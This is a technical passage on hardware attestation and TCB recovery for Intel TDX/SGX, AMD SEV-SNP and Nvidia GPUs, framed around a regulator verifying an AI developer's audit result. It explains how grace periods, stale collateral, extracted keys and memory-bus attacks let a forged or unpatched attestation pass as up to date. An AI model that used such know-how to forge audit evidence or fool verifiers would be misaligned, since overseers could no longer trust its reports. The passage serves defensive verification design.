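| 21 | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 (TDX only) | A new TDX module |

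Intel will probably carry out another recovery for the TDX flaws it disclosed on August 11, 2026, but the advisory gives no recovery number. If Intel keeps to its usual schedule, those flaws will affect the default status in August 2027.

The delay makes a large difference to an audit. If the regulator in the running example receives the developer's result in April 2026 and uses the default settings, her verifier will apply the table of recovery 18, from November 2024. A 4th-generation Xeon server would pass as UpToDate without any of the fixes from August 2025 or February 2026, and she would have no indication that its operator could have taken over a virtual machine during migration. Even in December 2026, the standard table will still be that of recovery 20, so a server missing only the February fixes will keep its UpToDate status until February 10, 2027.

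Under the standard table, UpToDate means only that a machine met the requirements of the advisories that Intel enforced a year earlier. A machine with this status can still lack the latest updates and have known flaws, which conflicts with Intel's own definition of the term.

### Why Intel waits, and what Fortanix objected to

Intel says it allows the grace period because, if every unpatched machine counted as out of date from the day of disclosure, a service that accepts only up-to-date machines could suddenly shut out a large share of its users. In *Platform TCB*, Intel adds that a cloud company needs time to update all its servers, and that customers may also have to change their own software.

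This is a good reason for a payment service or a messaging app, where a rejected report means an outage. It is a weaker reason for an audit, because a regulator who rejects a report loses one result and can ask the developer to repair the server and run the query again. Rejecting a report is a bigger problem when the audit records a temporary condition, such as the energy a computation used, because a second run can't reproduce it.

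Fortanix objected to how Intel introduced the longer period. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) recounts that different valid tables used to be at most six weeks apart. For the March 2024 recovery, Intel kept the older table valid for up to six months after disclosure, and for the November 2024 recovery it extended this to 12 months. A verifier that relied only on Intel's root certificate could not tell which valid table it had received. An operator could therefore leave a server unpatched for a year and supply the older table without the customer noticing.

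The operator often supplies the table. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, forbids production systems from fetching verification collateral from Intel each time they need it. They have to use a cache, which the company that runs the servers may also run. The collateral expires 30 days after download, but the operator can still supply the older table because Intel continues to issue fresh copies of it.

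Fortanix reported the weakness to Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of the current recovery numbers and their dates. A verifier that receives a table can now look up its number in the list and reject the table if it is too old. The list helps a regulator only if the regulator's verification software makes this check. Beekman points out that somebody has to add the check and decide which numbers are recent enough.

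The regulator can also ask for a table between the early and standard ones. Scott_R_Intel describes a case where a second recovery begins before the first is 12 months old. The early table then belongs to the second recovery and the standard table to the recovery before both, so a verifier that wants the first recovery's table has to request it by number. In April 2026, the regulator could have used this option to require the August 2025 repairs while giving operators more time for the February ones.

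### Setting a policy

A status is only an input to the relying party's decision. Google says in its review of TDX that customers can trust an environment only after confirming that it meets their own security policy.

Intel also offers a service, Trust Authority, that verifies reports for customers. It applies each new table as soon as Intel publishes it, unlike the default setting described above. Trust Authority can therefore rate a report as out of date on the same day that a verifier using the standard table rates it as up to date.

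Intel provides sample rules for customers who find the immediate change too strict. One accepts any machine whose TCB level is dated on or after a chosen day. Another accepts an out-of-date machine for seven months after the date of its TCB level. A server at a level dated August 12, 2025 would pass the second rule until March 12, 2026, about a month after Intel disclosed the February flaws.

That rule is based on the age of the level, which is a poor guide to the danger. It allows the same extra month whether the new flaw leaks a few bytes or gives the host full control. Intel's remaining samples instead reject a machine if certain advisory numbers appear in its result. This suits an audit better, because the regulator could accept a machine with an unrepaired memory leak, which would leave the count of payments correct, and reject any machine on which the host could have changed the count.

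### Corrections to the tables and the software

Rules based on advisory numbers work only if the list of advisories is complete. After recovery 18, Intel found that its verification library could omit advisories about the TDX module, although the status and date were still correct. A regulator whose software was set to reject machines with a particular TDX flaw might have accepted one because its advisory was missing. Intel fixed the library in version 1.24, released in late 2025. In an August 2026 advisory that apparently concerns the same defect, Intel (2026) reports that versions 1.14 to 1.23 omitted security-relevant information.

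The tables can contain mistakes too. In May 2025, the early table for recovery 19 was stricter than Intel intended. According to *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, by Scott_R_Intel, it required a new BIOS on several chips, including 3rd-generation Xeon processors, although microcode loaded by the operating system would have been enough. Intel scheduled the correction for August 8. For almost three months, operators who had repaired these machines correctly could not get the best status. After the correction, operators needed new certificates and verifiers had to refresh their caches.

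Intel also makes changes outside the numbered recoveries. In April 2026, for instance, it announced that it would update one platform's attestation data to refer to a revised advisory (Intel, 2026).

Intel stops examining a processor for flaws when its servicing lifetime ends. From the next recovery onward, Intel gives machines with that processor no positive status, even if no one has found a new flaw in them. A regulator who sees OutOfDate should therefore check the reason, because the status can mean either a known flaw or the end of Intel's support.

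### AMD leaves the minimum to the verifier

Restoring trust in AMD's SEV-SNP takes fewer steps. Its attestation key depends on the firmware versions, so an update produces a new key and certificate, as on Intel's machines.

AMD, however, does not publish a signed table that assigns a status to each version. Its security bulletins list the versions that contain each fix, and every verifier has to use those lists to set its own minimum. A regulator has no 12-month delay to overlook, but she has to raise her minimum herself. If she set it before February 2025 and never raised it, she would still accept machines that are open to the EntrySign microcode flaw. Her software would report a valid signature and versions above the minimum.

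She also has to know which version numbers to check. AMD's firmware specification for SEV-SNP puts several sets of them into each report, because an operator can install new firmware provisionally before making it permanent:

- The current version is the firmware that is running when the chip signs.
- The committed version is the lowest to which the operator can return. Committing an update raises it.
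- The reported version is the one from which the chip derives the signing key. An operator can hold it below the current version, for example until all the servers in a fleet have the update.
- The launch version is the firmware that was running when the virtual machine started.

Suppose version 10 of a firmware component contains a fix, and a report lists 10 as the current version and 8 as the committed version. The fix was active when the chip signed the report, but the operator could have rolled back to version 8 before or after that moment. This matters more for an audit that runs for hours than for a login that takes a second. The regulator should therefore apply her minimum to the committed and launch versions as well as the reported one. The check still depends on the chip's root secret being safe, and Shen and Qin showed on EPYC Milan that an attacker can extract it.

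### Nvidia publishes reference measurements

Nvidia's method for GPUs relies less on version counters. A GPU with confidential computing signs a report containing measurements of its firmware and state. The verifier compares these with reference values, which Nvidia publishes in a signed file for each version of the driver and of the GPU's startup firmware. A verifier can do the comparison itself or send the report to Nvidia's attestation service.

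If a version is flawed, Nvidia can revoke the certificate behind that version's reference file, and verifiers that check for revocation will no longer accept it. The relying party can also require a minimum driver version. For an audit that uses a GPU, the regulator therefore has to maintain separate policies for the processor and the GPU, and a flaw in either can undermine the result.

### How long repairs took under SGX

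The best-known study of TCB recovery in practice is *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, who first released their findings in 2022. They found that fixes for SGX flaws took a long time to reach affected machines. Even after a motherboard vendor released a new BIOS, owners had to find and install it, and many home users never update their BIOS.

Companies that relied on SGX had to decide what to do about these customers. One of the study's cases is PowerDVD, a program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on personal computers and used SGX to prevent copying. Its maker accepted machines that attestation had marked as outdated. A stricter policy would have prevented paying customers from watching their discs, the kind of outage Intel's grace period is meant to avoid. The other case is Secret, the blockchain that the WireTap team later attacked. Van Schaik and colleagues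 concluded that neither product met its original security goals, and attributed this to slow updates and a complicated manual process.

Intel planned to enforce a set of fixes through its production attestation service from July 19, 2022. After the updates caused malfunctions on some of the affected products, Intel postponed enforcement, aiming to start no later than April 18, 2023. The fixes still worked against the flaws, but during the delay a relying party could not use Intel's attestation status to find out who had installed them.

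Intel has since removed SGX from its newer processors for home computers, so most of the machines that matter for audits are now servers run by professional administrators. Operators can now apply more of the fixes without a reboot, using the SGX procedure described earlier or a replacement TDX module. Recovery 21 required only a new module, so nobody had to wait for a motherboard vendor. But Recovery 20 required a new BIOS, and a developer who audits its agent on a server in its own building still depends on the manufacturer for that.

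PowerDVD's customers had no reason to hide an old BIOS from the company, but a developer who wants to falsify an audit has a reason to keep a vulnerable server and benefits from the longer grace period. Updates have become easier to install since the SGX.Fail study, yet the default tables now give an operator a year before an unrepaired machine loses its good status.

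## What happens when no update can repair the flaw?

TCB recovery works only if the flaw is in something the chip maker can replace. Intel distinguishes the parts of SGX that it can update through software or firmware from those that nobody can change, such as the processor's logic. The memory encryption circuit is one of the parts that nobody can change, and WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all exploit the way it encrypts.

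### Encryption that repeats itself

Current server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. In simplified form, the processor stores

`C = E(K, address, data)`

where K is the memory encryption key. As long as K stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always puts the same ciphertext C on the memory bus. Suppose the query program in the running example keeps a flag at a fixed address, with 1 for an approved payment and 0 for an unapproved one. If nothing else in that block of memory changes, someone recording the bus sees only two ciphertexts there and can count how often each occurs without knowing K.

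Signing keys leak in a similar way. In the attack by Chuang and colleagues, the signing code repeatedly reads from a table, and the bits of a secret number determine which entry it reads. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of every entry can match each read to its entry, which reveals the secret bits and eventually the key.

Intel's older SGX processors for home computers resisted these attacks. As Sakurai explains in *TEE Anchor* (2026), their encryption also used a value that changed with every write. Intel discontinued that design, partly because it was slow. According to Chuang and colleagues, the newer design raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte but removed protection against replaying old memory contents. Returning to the old design would not help, because an audit that runs a large language model needs far more than 512 megabytes.

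Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in current processors. The researchers expect attacks on the memory bus to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Sakurai considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of 2026. Even if Intel or AMD releases a better design, servers already in use will keep the flaw until their owners replace them.

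### What Intel and AMD exclude

Neither company treats these attacks as a failure of its product. In its announcement about the work of Chuang and colleagues, Intel repeated its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In a bulletin published the same day, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations.

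The exclusion assumes that the company hosting the machine won't physically attack it. Asad and colleagues explain that a cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor and has custody of the hardware. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor, but not against someone with physical access to the hardware. The assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company with guarded buildings and many customers to lose. It is much less reasonable if the developer in the running example runs the audit on its own server, because the regulator then has to trust the company she is auditing not to open the server's case.

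Since Intel doesn't count the attack as a flaw in SGX or TDX, it has not started a TCB recovery for it. There is no fix to install and no higher security version number to require, so a server with an interposer attached can still have the status UpToDate. Rules that reject machines by advisory number don't help either, because Intel published an announcement about TEE.fail, not one of the advisories that its tables refer to. The attack also has no CVE number, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. For AMD machines, the regulator can raise her minimum version, but no version contains a fix.

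### Revoking one key at a time

Intel can still withdraw its endorsement of a particular machine's key through a certificate revocation list, a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. When a verifier checks a quote, it rejects the quote if the list includes the serial number of the certificate for the machine's provisioning certification key, however new the machine's firmware is.

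For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues built a bot that created false attestation reports with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists and asking everyone who verifies SGX or TDX quotes to make sure their copy dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, 2025. A verifier with the new list should reject the bot's quotes. However, the sample verification tool that the researchers supplied with the bot came with an older copy of the list, and Intel warned that this tool would continue to accept the false quotes.

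In an audit, a developer whose key Intel revoked yesterday could send the regulator last week's revocation list, because verification collateral stays valid for 30 days and often comes from the operator's cache. The regulator can prevent this by downloading the list directly from Intel.

Revocation also affects results from audits that really ran. The revocation list identifies certificates, not individual reports, so every result that depends on a revoked certificate fails the check.

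### Leaks that nobody reports

Intel could revoke the bot's key because the researchers had used it openly. A developer who wanted to falsify an audit would keep the key secret and might use it only once. The forged quote would pass every check, so neither the regulator nor Intel would have reason to suspect it. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a key to contact its security team. Sakurai points out that the vendor may take some time to revoke the key even after such a report.

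A stolen key becomes less useful after a microcode update because it is tied to the old version, which Intel's tables will eventually rate as out of date. But the operator can install the update and extract the new key in the same way. After an update that replaces only the TDX module, like the one in February 2026, a thief doesn't need a new key, because the certification key depends on the hardware and the enclave that holds it, according to Intel's specification for these certificates. The module's version is part of the report, where a forger can enter any number.

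It is also unclear how an honest owner can restore trust in a machine whose key may have leaked. In the Intel forum post *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod asked which recovery procedure Intel supports, whether it requires a full TCB recovery, and when verifiers would start rejecting the stolen key. Elod also asked whether inspecting a server and then locking it away would be enough, out of concern that someone could extract a processor's key months or years before its next owner installs it, and use the key later. The post had no replies at the end of November 2025.

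Intel engineers have since described a reset that might help, although they recommend it for another purpose. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a standard format for certifying who owns a machine. They advise the operator to perform an "SGX Factory Reset" when a machine changes hands, which gives it a new identity so that ownership certificates for the old one no longer apply. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* proposes using the reset to recover from TEE.fail, because quotes forged under the old identity would not match the current ownership certificate. Sakurai suggests that organizations could also reset machines when they first install them, which would address Elod's concern about second-hand processors.

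Even after the reset, a regulator who doesn't check ownership certificates would accept the stolen key unless Intel also revoked it. The reset also doesn't make an earlier audit result trustworthy, because that result carries the old identity and anyone with the old key could have produced it.

### Keys that outlive the fix

Even when an update repairs a flaw, keys that leaked earlier may remain valid. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) describe an extreme case in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*. They extracted the private endorsement keys of three first-generation AMD EPYC processors. SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, relied on these keys to prove to a customer that a machine was genuine.

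AMD had already fixed the firmware flaws that made this possible, but the processors accepted older firmware as long as it had AMD's signature. An operator could therefore reinstall the vulnerable version and extract the key. Nor did updating the firmware afterwards make the stolen key invalid, because the processor derived it only from a secret in its fuses:

`chip key = KDF(chip secret)`

A key derivation function (KDF) computes a key from a secret. The key it produced was the same under every firmware version and stayed valid for the life of the chip. With one extracted key, a cloud company could pretend to offer SEV on machines that did not have it. Buhren and colleagues concluded that a software update alone could not solve the problem, and gave AMD the extracted keys so it could revoke their certificates.

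They also proposed making the key depend on the versions of two pieces of firmware, the security processor's operating system and the SEV firmware:

`s₁ = KDF(operating system version, chip secret)`

`s₂ = KDF(SEV firmware version, s₁)`

`chip key = KDF(s₂)`

With SEV-SNP, AMD likewise tied the key to the firmware version, but used the chain of hashes described earlier. Its design also keeps the root seed away from the replaceable firmware. Shen and Qin note that AMD lets newer firmware compute the keys of older versions so that an updated machine can still attest as an older version. The 2019 proposal would have protected old audit results better, because someone who stole the secrets of one operating system version could not have used them to compute the keys of earlier versions.

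Both designs fail if an attacker obtains the secret at the start of the derivation, so Shen and Qin's extraction of the root seed from EPYC Milan has much the same effect as the 2019 attack. AMD patched the attack's entry point, but they found that an operator can reinstall the vulnerable firmware, because Milan does not prevent rollback of that component and AMD can't change the code that loads it. Milan servers therefore remain open to extraction. AMD's newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs are not vulnerable to this entry point, because they also check the firmware after decrypting it.

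Shen and Qin reported the seed extraction to AMD on April 8, 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depended on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The attack does begin with that flaw, but AMD's fix for it relied on the version-bound keys, which an attacker with the root seed can defeat.

Intel's processors also contain permanent secrets. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies reported that he had read two SGX root keys from an Intel processor. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, Intel's certification keys derive from these root keys, and he got at least one of them from a low-cost Celeron that Intel had discontinued years before. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to the systems, which lacked the latest mitigations and a recommended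 setting. The case has little bearing on current servers, but updating the Celeron afterwards would not have replaced the root keys in its fuses.

### Revocation without identifying the machine

Intel's revocation lists now refer to certificates that each belong to one machine. Foreshadow attacked Intel's older scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which used group signatures to hide the signer's identity. Intel still needed a way to exclude leaked keys under EPID, and *CacheQuote* (Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how this worked.

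Each machine had a secret number f, which Intel had signed. For every signature, the machine chose a random value B and computed

`K = Bᶠ`

The signature contained B, K and a zero-knowledge proof that the signer knew an f for which K = Bᶠ and that Intel had not revoked this f. B changed each time, so K did too, and nobody without f could tell that two signatures came from the same machine. But once f leaked, anyone who knew it could compute Bᶠ and compare the result with K.

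A small example uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose a machine with f = 3 signs twice, choosing B = 4 and then B = 9:

`4³ = 64, remainder 18`

`9³ = 729, remainder 16`

The pairs (4, 18) and (9, 16) have no obvious connection. But a verifier who knows that f = 3 has leaked can repeat both calculations, get 18 and 16, and reject both signatures. A machine with f = 5 and B = 4 would produce 12 instead of 18, so its signature would pass. In practice, the numbers are too large for anyone to find f by trying every possibility.

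Intel's attestation service, which Intel has since retired, verified the quotes and checked for revocation. EPID protected the privacy of machine owners, but it was poorly suited to audits because a regulator could not check whether a signature came from the server she had approved.

### What the regulator can learn from the status

Suppose the developer in the running example ran the March query on its own TDX server, and the result passed as UpToDate in April 2026. By then, TEE.fail had been public for almost six months. The status would have been the same whether or not the developer had extracted the server's key, because it depends on version numbers, which the attack doesn't change. If Intel later rates the server as out of date, it will be because of a different flaw or the end of support, so the new status won't reveal a physical attack either.

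If the server's certificate is on Intel's revocation list, the regulator has good reason to distrust the result. If it isn't, she knows only that Intel has not revoked the key. To judge whether the developer could have extracted the key, she has to find out where the server was and who had access to it, and a standard Intel quote doesn't include either.

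## What does an old result say when it is checked again?

An audit result can pass a check one year and fail the same check the next, although nobody has changed a byte of the file. The processor's signature covers only the report. Whether the machine counts as trustworthy also depends on the verification collateral and on the date that the verifier uses. In simplified form,

`verdict = V(R, C, t)`

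where R is the attestation report with its signature, C is the collateral and t is the date. R never changes, but Intel replaces C at every TCB recovery, and t depends on when someone opens the file.

### The same file on four dates

Suppose the developer in the running example ran the March query on April 1, 2025, in a TDX virtual machine on a 5th-generation Xeon server. The server had no unsafe settings and had every fix from recovery 18, which Intel began on November 12, 2024. The regulator accepts only the status UpToDate. She checks the file on four dates, each time with both the early table and the standard table. Intel publishes the early table at disclosure and normally publishes the standard table 12 months later.

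| Date of the check | Early table | Standard table |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2025 | Recovery 18: UpToDate | Recovery 17: UpToDate |
| June 1, 2025 | Recovery 19: UpToDate | Recovery 17: UpToDate |
| September 1, 2025 | Recovery 20: OutOfDate | Recovery 17: UpToDate |
| September 1, 2026 | Recovery 21 or later: OutOfDate | Recovery 20: OutOfDate |

On the day of the audit, the server met the requirements of recovery 18, the newest at the time. The standard table was one recovery behind because, as Beekman notes, Intel applied the full 12-month delay to recovery 18, so the server had more fixes than that table required.

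Recovery 19 followed on May 13, 2025. It required no change to this server because, according to Intel, none of the four flaws it addressed affects the 5th-generation Xeon. In such cases, Intel certifies the existing version again under the new date. The April report would therefore get a later TCB date when checked in June than it had in April, although the server had not changed.

Recovery 20 began on August 12, 2025, and four of its six advisories affect this processor. The fixes require a new BIOS and TDX module, and the version numbers in the April report are too low to match them. On September 1, a verifier with the early table therefore returns OutOfDate, while one with default settings still returns UpToDate. Intel's service also supplies the tables in between on request, so the regulator could choose among four valid tables that day, those of recoveries 17 to 20. Only the table for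 recovery 20 would make her reject the result.

The table for recovery 20 became the standard one on August 12, 2026, so by September 1 both tables give OutOfDate. By then the early table also requires the February 2026 fixes, which the server lacked too. With default settings, the verdict changed exactly a year after Intel disclosed the flaws, although nobody had learned anything new about the audit that day.

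In the documentation for its quote verification library, Intel classes OutOfDate as a result that needs more analysis before anyone relies on the machine, not as a failed signature. Intel treats an invalid signature or the status Revoked as final, and tells callers not to apply a more lenient policy to either. The regulator who rejects the April result is therefore applying her own rule, chosen from at least three possible rules.

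### Judging by today's collateral

Imamura takes the strictest position. He lets developers show the same audit report many times, but only while the TCB that produced it remains trusted. If a recovery revokes that TCB, the report fails verification and the developer has to run the audit again on the repaired platform.

The other half of his design certifies that a binary came from a particular source. If a new run compiles that source into a different binary, the new binary's measurement won't match the program already in use, and the developer has to replace that program as well. A reproducible build avoids this.

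Imamura writes that the vendor "revokes" the affected version, but in the example Intel only marked it OutOfDate. A regulator who follows Imamura therefore has to decide to count OutOfDate as a failure. She also has to choose which of today's tables to use, because in September 2025 that choice alone determined the outcome.

The rule is simple to apply and requires no old files. It works well where the developer still has the logs and can easily repeat the query. Its weakness is that it applies the machine's current status to a past computation, so it rejects the April result even if the new flaws only let an attacker read some memory and not change the count.

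The check can also accept a forged result while rejecting the genuine result from April 2025. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated server, and someone who does the same today can use that key to make the forgery.

Somebody also has to repeat the check. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits blockchain software, notes in its review of Flashtestations, a blockchain registry of machines that have passed attestation, that the registry relies on outsiders to call a function when an attestation becomes invalid. Anyone may call it, but if nobody does so promptly, the machine stays listed as trusted. Similarly, a result that a regulator files as "valid" will stay marked that way, even after it becomes invalid, unless someone checks it again.

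### Accepting only results newer than the last flaw

A cruder version of this rule compares dates instead of version numbers. *RA-WEBs* (Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for people to check a TEE-based web service without installing any software. A separate verifier checks the service's attestation and shows the outcome on a web page.

The paper's appendix proposes an extension for vulnerable processors. The verifier would record when each service registered its evidence and when the latest vulnerability in the service's type of TEE was officially confirmed. It would warn the user if the service registered before that confirmation. The paper's threat model excludes physical and side-channel attacks.

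The rule suits a web service, which can register again after an update and continue working, but it is severe for audit results. Intel's disclosures of May 13, 2025, August 12, 2025, and February 10, 2026, were 91 and 182 days apart. If the regulator counted each as a new vulnerability in TDX, the April result would fail on May 13, after only 42 days, because of flaws that didn't affect its processor.

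A recent date also doesn't prove that anyone installed the fix. Akama and colleagues write that failing the date comparison indicates an unpatched machine, but a machine that passes may also be unpatched. For example, the developer could have registered a new result from the same unrepaired server on September 1, 2025. Its date would be later than the August 12 disclosure, and a verifier using the standard table would have accepted its version numbers. The date comparison therefore helps only if the verifier also requires the new fixes.

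### Judging by the collateral of the day

The regulator could instead decide that a result stays valid if it passed when it was made. She would check the report against the tables from April 1, 2025, with the verifier's date set to that day. The April result would then pass in 2026 and any later year.

There is a good argument for judging an old result by the Intel table that was current at the time of the audit. The developer had installed every fix that table required. The verdict also shouldn't depend on when somebody opens the file, because one result may have many readers who need the same answer, such as the court in Schnabl and colleagues' self-driving car example.

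But this rule treats flaws not yet disclosed as if they didn't exist. For example, Intel didn't disclose the migration flaw CVE-2025-30513 until February 2026. A regulator who judged solely by the April tables would have to ignore it, even if she later learned that the developer had known about the flaw and moved the virtual machine during the audit.

Checking a result against the collateral from its own date is most dangerous when someone has stolen a key. Intel's revocation lists have included the key from Chuang and colleagues' bot only since November 2025. Anyone with that key could date a forged result October 2025 and ask the regulator to check it against that month's lists, which would not reveal that the key had been stolen. The regulator should therefore use today's revocation lists, even if she uses an old table. She also needs independent evidence that the result existed on its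 stated date, because a developer who can choose the date can choose collateral that lets the result pass.

"Valid when made" can also be ambiguous. If the developer had run the query on September 1, 2025, without updating the server, the result would have failed when checked against the early table and passed against the standard one. The regulator has to specify the table in advance, because otherwise the developer will choose the more lenient one afterwards.

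### Judging by what is now known about that day

The remaining approach uses today's knowledge to ask about the past. Could someone have exploited the flaw on that machine on April 1, 2025?

Today's table is a useful starting point because it also lists older versions, each with a date and usually with the advisories that still apply. According to Intel, a date on or after an advisory's publication date means the machine had the fix for that advisory and for every earlier one. An OutOfDate result can therefore still show which flaws the server was protected against.

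For the April server, the regulator would find four missing advisories from recovery 20 and two from recovery 21. She then has to examine each one:

- Was the flaw already in the software that the server was running?
- Could an attacker have used it to change the count, or only to read the logs?
- Does anything in the report rule the attack out?

The last question may be enough for the migration flaw, because the report shows whether the owner had allowed migration. Each of the other flaw types also needs its own assessment, which a status such as OutOfDate can't provide.

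The question about the software is often hard to answer because Intel's list of recoveries gives the version that fixes each flaw, but not the version that introduced it. Without better information, the regulator would have to assume that the flaw was already present. She should also use the corrected version of Intel's verification library, even for an old report, so that her list of advisories is complete.

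If the regulator rejects every result from a machine that someone could have attacked, she will eventually reject almost every result. Other 5th-generation Xeon servers running the same TDX module had the same flaws on April 1, and their owners had no way to know. Most processors in use today probably have flaws that researchers will find later. An exploitable flaw is a reason to look for further evidence, but it doesn't show that anyone exploited it.

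The answer is also provisional. In January 2026, the regulator would have had four advisories to consider, and a month later, six. Her list would not include physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Even so, of the three approaches, only this one addresses the regulator's question of whether the count was reliable when the processor signed it.

### What the regulator has to save

To judge the April result by the collateral of the time, the regulator needs files that Intel doesn't provide indefinitely. According to Intel's documentation, its service supplies only the current standard table and newer ones, and returns the error "410 Gone" for anything older. On September 1, 2026, the regulator could no longer download the tables for recoveries 17, 18 and 19, under which the April result passed.

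| File | Where it comes from | Can the regulator get it years later? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for the signing key | Usually included in the quote | Yes, if she has the quote |
| TCB table for the processor model | Intel's certification service | Only until the standard table moves past that recovery |
| Accepted versions of the quoting enclave | Intel's certification service | Only until the standard version moves past that recovery |
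| Revocation lists | Intel's certification service | The service has no option for requesting an earlier list |

Someone who judges an old result by what is now known needs fewer old files, because today's table lists the missing fixes. The old files still help to show whether the developer had installed every fix available at the time, which matters if the regulator suspects that the developer kept a vulnerable server on purpose.

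A regulator should record the download date of every file, because a recovery number doesn't identify a table's exact contents. The early table for recovery 19 turned out to be too strict, and Scott_R_Intel announced a correction under the same number. A result from a correctly repaired 3rd-generation Xeon could fail in June 2025 and pass after the correction. If the regulator had saved only "table 19", she would not know which version had produced her verdict.

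The files carry Intel's signatures, so she can accept copies from anyone and check that they haven't been altered. But the signatures don't show that a collection is complete. A developer could keep the older of two valid tables and leave out the newer one.

AMD's SEV-SNP has no such table, so the equivalent record would be the minimum versions the regulator required on the day of the audit and the security bulletins she based them on.

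### An archive that nobody was keeping

Blockchain developers noticed the lack of an independent archive of Intel's signed tables in August 2023, after researchers disclosed Downfall, a flaw that let attackers steal data and keys from SGX. For a short time, Intel's service returned either the updated table or the old, insecure one for the same processor, depending on whether the request used capital or lowercase letters. Intel had signed both tables, and someone who received the old one had no public collection to check it against. An attempt to save a copy through the Internet Archive failed because the Archive couldn't handle the request.

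Developers have since worked on several ways to distribute these files through blockchains, which keep a public history of what is stored on them. *Golden source of TEE collateral*, a discussion on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain organization, considers how a client could check that it had received the right files from such a source. One participant notes that the service would still depend on Intel for the original files.

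Automata, which provides attestation tools for blockchains, has a contract that checks the signature on Intel's list of recovery numbers and then stores the list. The list helps a regulator find out which tables Intel supported at a given time, but she still needs the tables themselves to repeat an old check.

These projects serve applications that must decide whether to trust a machine now. An audit archive must also keep superseded files for as long as anyone may rely on the results. A regulator can't assume that a blockchain service will keep these files for her, but she could easily save one set of collateral with each result on the day she receives it.

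### Running a verifier with a past date

Intel's verification library can repeat an old check. The caller can supply the collateral and must supply a date. The library compares that date with the expiry dates of the certificates, revocation lists and tables. According to the documentation, callers are expected to use either a trusted current time or a fixed date of their choice. To reproduce the original check, the regulator would load the collateral from April 2025 and set the date to April 1.

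If she sets today's date instead, the library still produces a verdict. It reports separately that some of the collateral has expired, but Intel states that expiry alone doesn't cause an error. Intel presents this as a way to give operators more time for updates, and says callers can ignore the expiry warning if they want a grace period longer than the usual 30 days. This also lets callers verify old records.

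This flexibility puts the responsibility on the caller. For a strict check, Intel requires a trusted current time, no expired collateral and a fully positive result. Software that ignores the expiry warning could accept a table from years ago for a machine asking to connect today. A regulator should therefore use separate procedures for old records and new results, and set the date herself.

The open-source verifier *dcap-qvl 0.3.0* handles expiry differently. It also lets the caller supply the collateral and a time, but it stops with an error if the table had expired by that time. The regulator can therefore use an archived table only by entering a date before it expired. Intel typically sets the expiry date 30 days after issue.

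The same program shows that the verdict can also depend on the software. Intel's method requires every version number to reach the level in the table. The code of dcap-qvl 0.3.0 compares the lists of numbers in the way a dictionary orders words, so the first number that differs decides. Take the invented server from the explanation of Intel's tables, which had microcode version 8 and BIOS component version 3, where the highest level required 7 and 4:

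`Intel's method: 8 ≥ 7, but 3 < 4, so the server does not reach the level`

`dcap-qvl 0.3.0: 8 > 7, so the server reaches the level`

Given the same report, table and date, one verifier returns OutOfDate and the other returns UpToDate. The regulator should save the name and version of her verification software along with the collateral, and repeat important checks with a second program.

### Results that fail although nothing has broken

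Old results can also lose their good status because Intel has stopped supporting the processor. After the end of servicing updates, Intel no longer provides updates to the general market but may sell extended support. From the next TCB recovery onward, it adds the marker INTEL-DOC-10000 to the processor's table. After the later end of the servicing lifetime, Intel adds INTEL-DOC-10001 at the next recovery and no longer gives machines with that processor any positive status.

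Intel explains on its forum that the markers appear only with the next recovery, so a machine can remain UpToDate for months after support has ended. This applies to the newest table, so a regulator using default settings would probably see the change a year later.

When this happens to the 5th-generation Xeon, every result signed on that processor will fail if the regulator judges it by current collateral, even if the server was fully patched. Imamura's rule would require the developer to update the server and repeat the audit, but no update restores the status, so the developer would have to repeat the audit on a different machine.

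The regulator can tell the two situations apart by the markers. An entry that begins with INTEL-SA refers to a security advisory, while INTEL-DOC-10001 refers to the end of support. If INTEL-DOC-10001 is the only entry, the status gives her no reason to doubt the old count, and she could accept the result using the collateral from the time of the count if she had saved it.

However, judging an old result by what is now known becomes harder because Intel has stopped examining the processor for flaws and warns that it may leave such processors out of its list of recoveries. If researchers later find a flaw in a newer Xeon, the regulator may not be able to learn from Intel whether the 5th-generation model had it too. A lack of new advisories for the old processor would not show that it was free of the flaw.

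## How likely is it that an earlier result was forged?

A forged result can carry the same valid signature as a genuine one, so the regulator has to use other evidence to judge how likely forgery is. She can start by asking who could exploit the flaw, when they became able to, and whether the result already existed by then.

### The exposure window in stages

The exposure window opens when a machine goes into use, but the number of people who can exploit the flaw grows in steps. Most of the relevant dates are public for Downfall, which Intel disclosed in 2023. An instruction meant to speed up memory reads leaked data from registers inside the processor, and another program on the same core could collect it (Moghimi, *Downfall*, 2023). The flaw affected SGX enclaves as well as ordinary programs.

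| Stage | Dates for Downfall | Who could exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| From the chip's sale until someone finds the flaw | From 2014 to an unknown date | Nobody yet |
| From private discovery to disclosure | Until August 8, 2023 | Whoever found it, and anyone they told |
| From disclosure until the operator installs the fix | Different for each machine | Anyone with the skill and the necessary access |
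| From the fix until verifiers reject the old keys | Different for each verifier | Anyone who had already copied a key |

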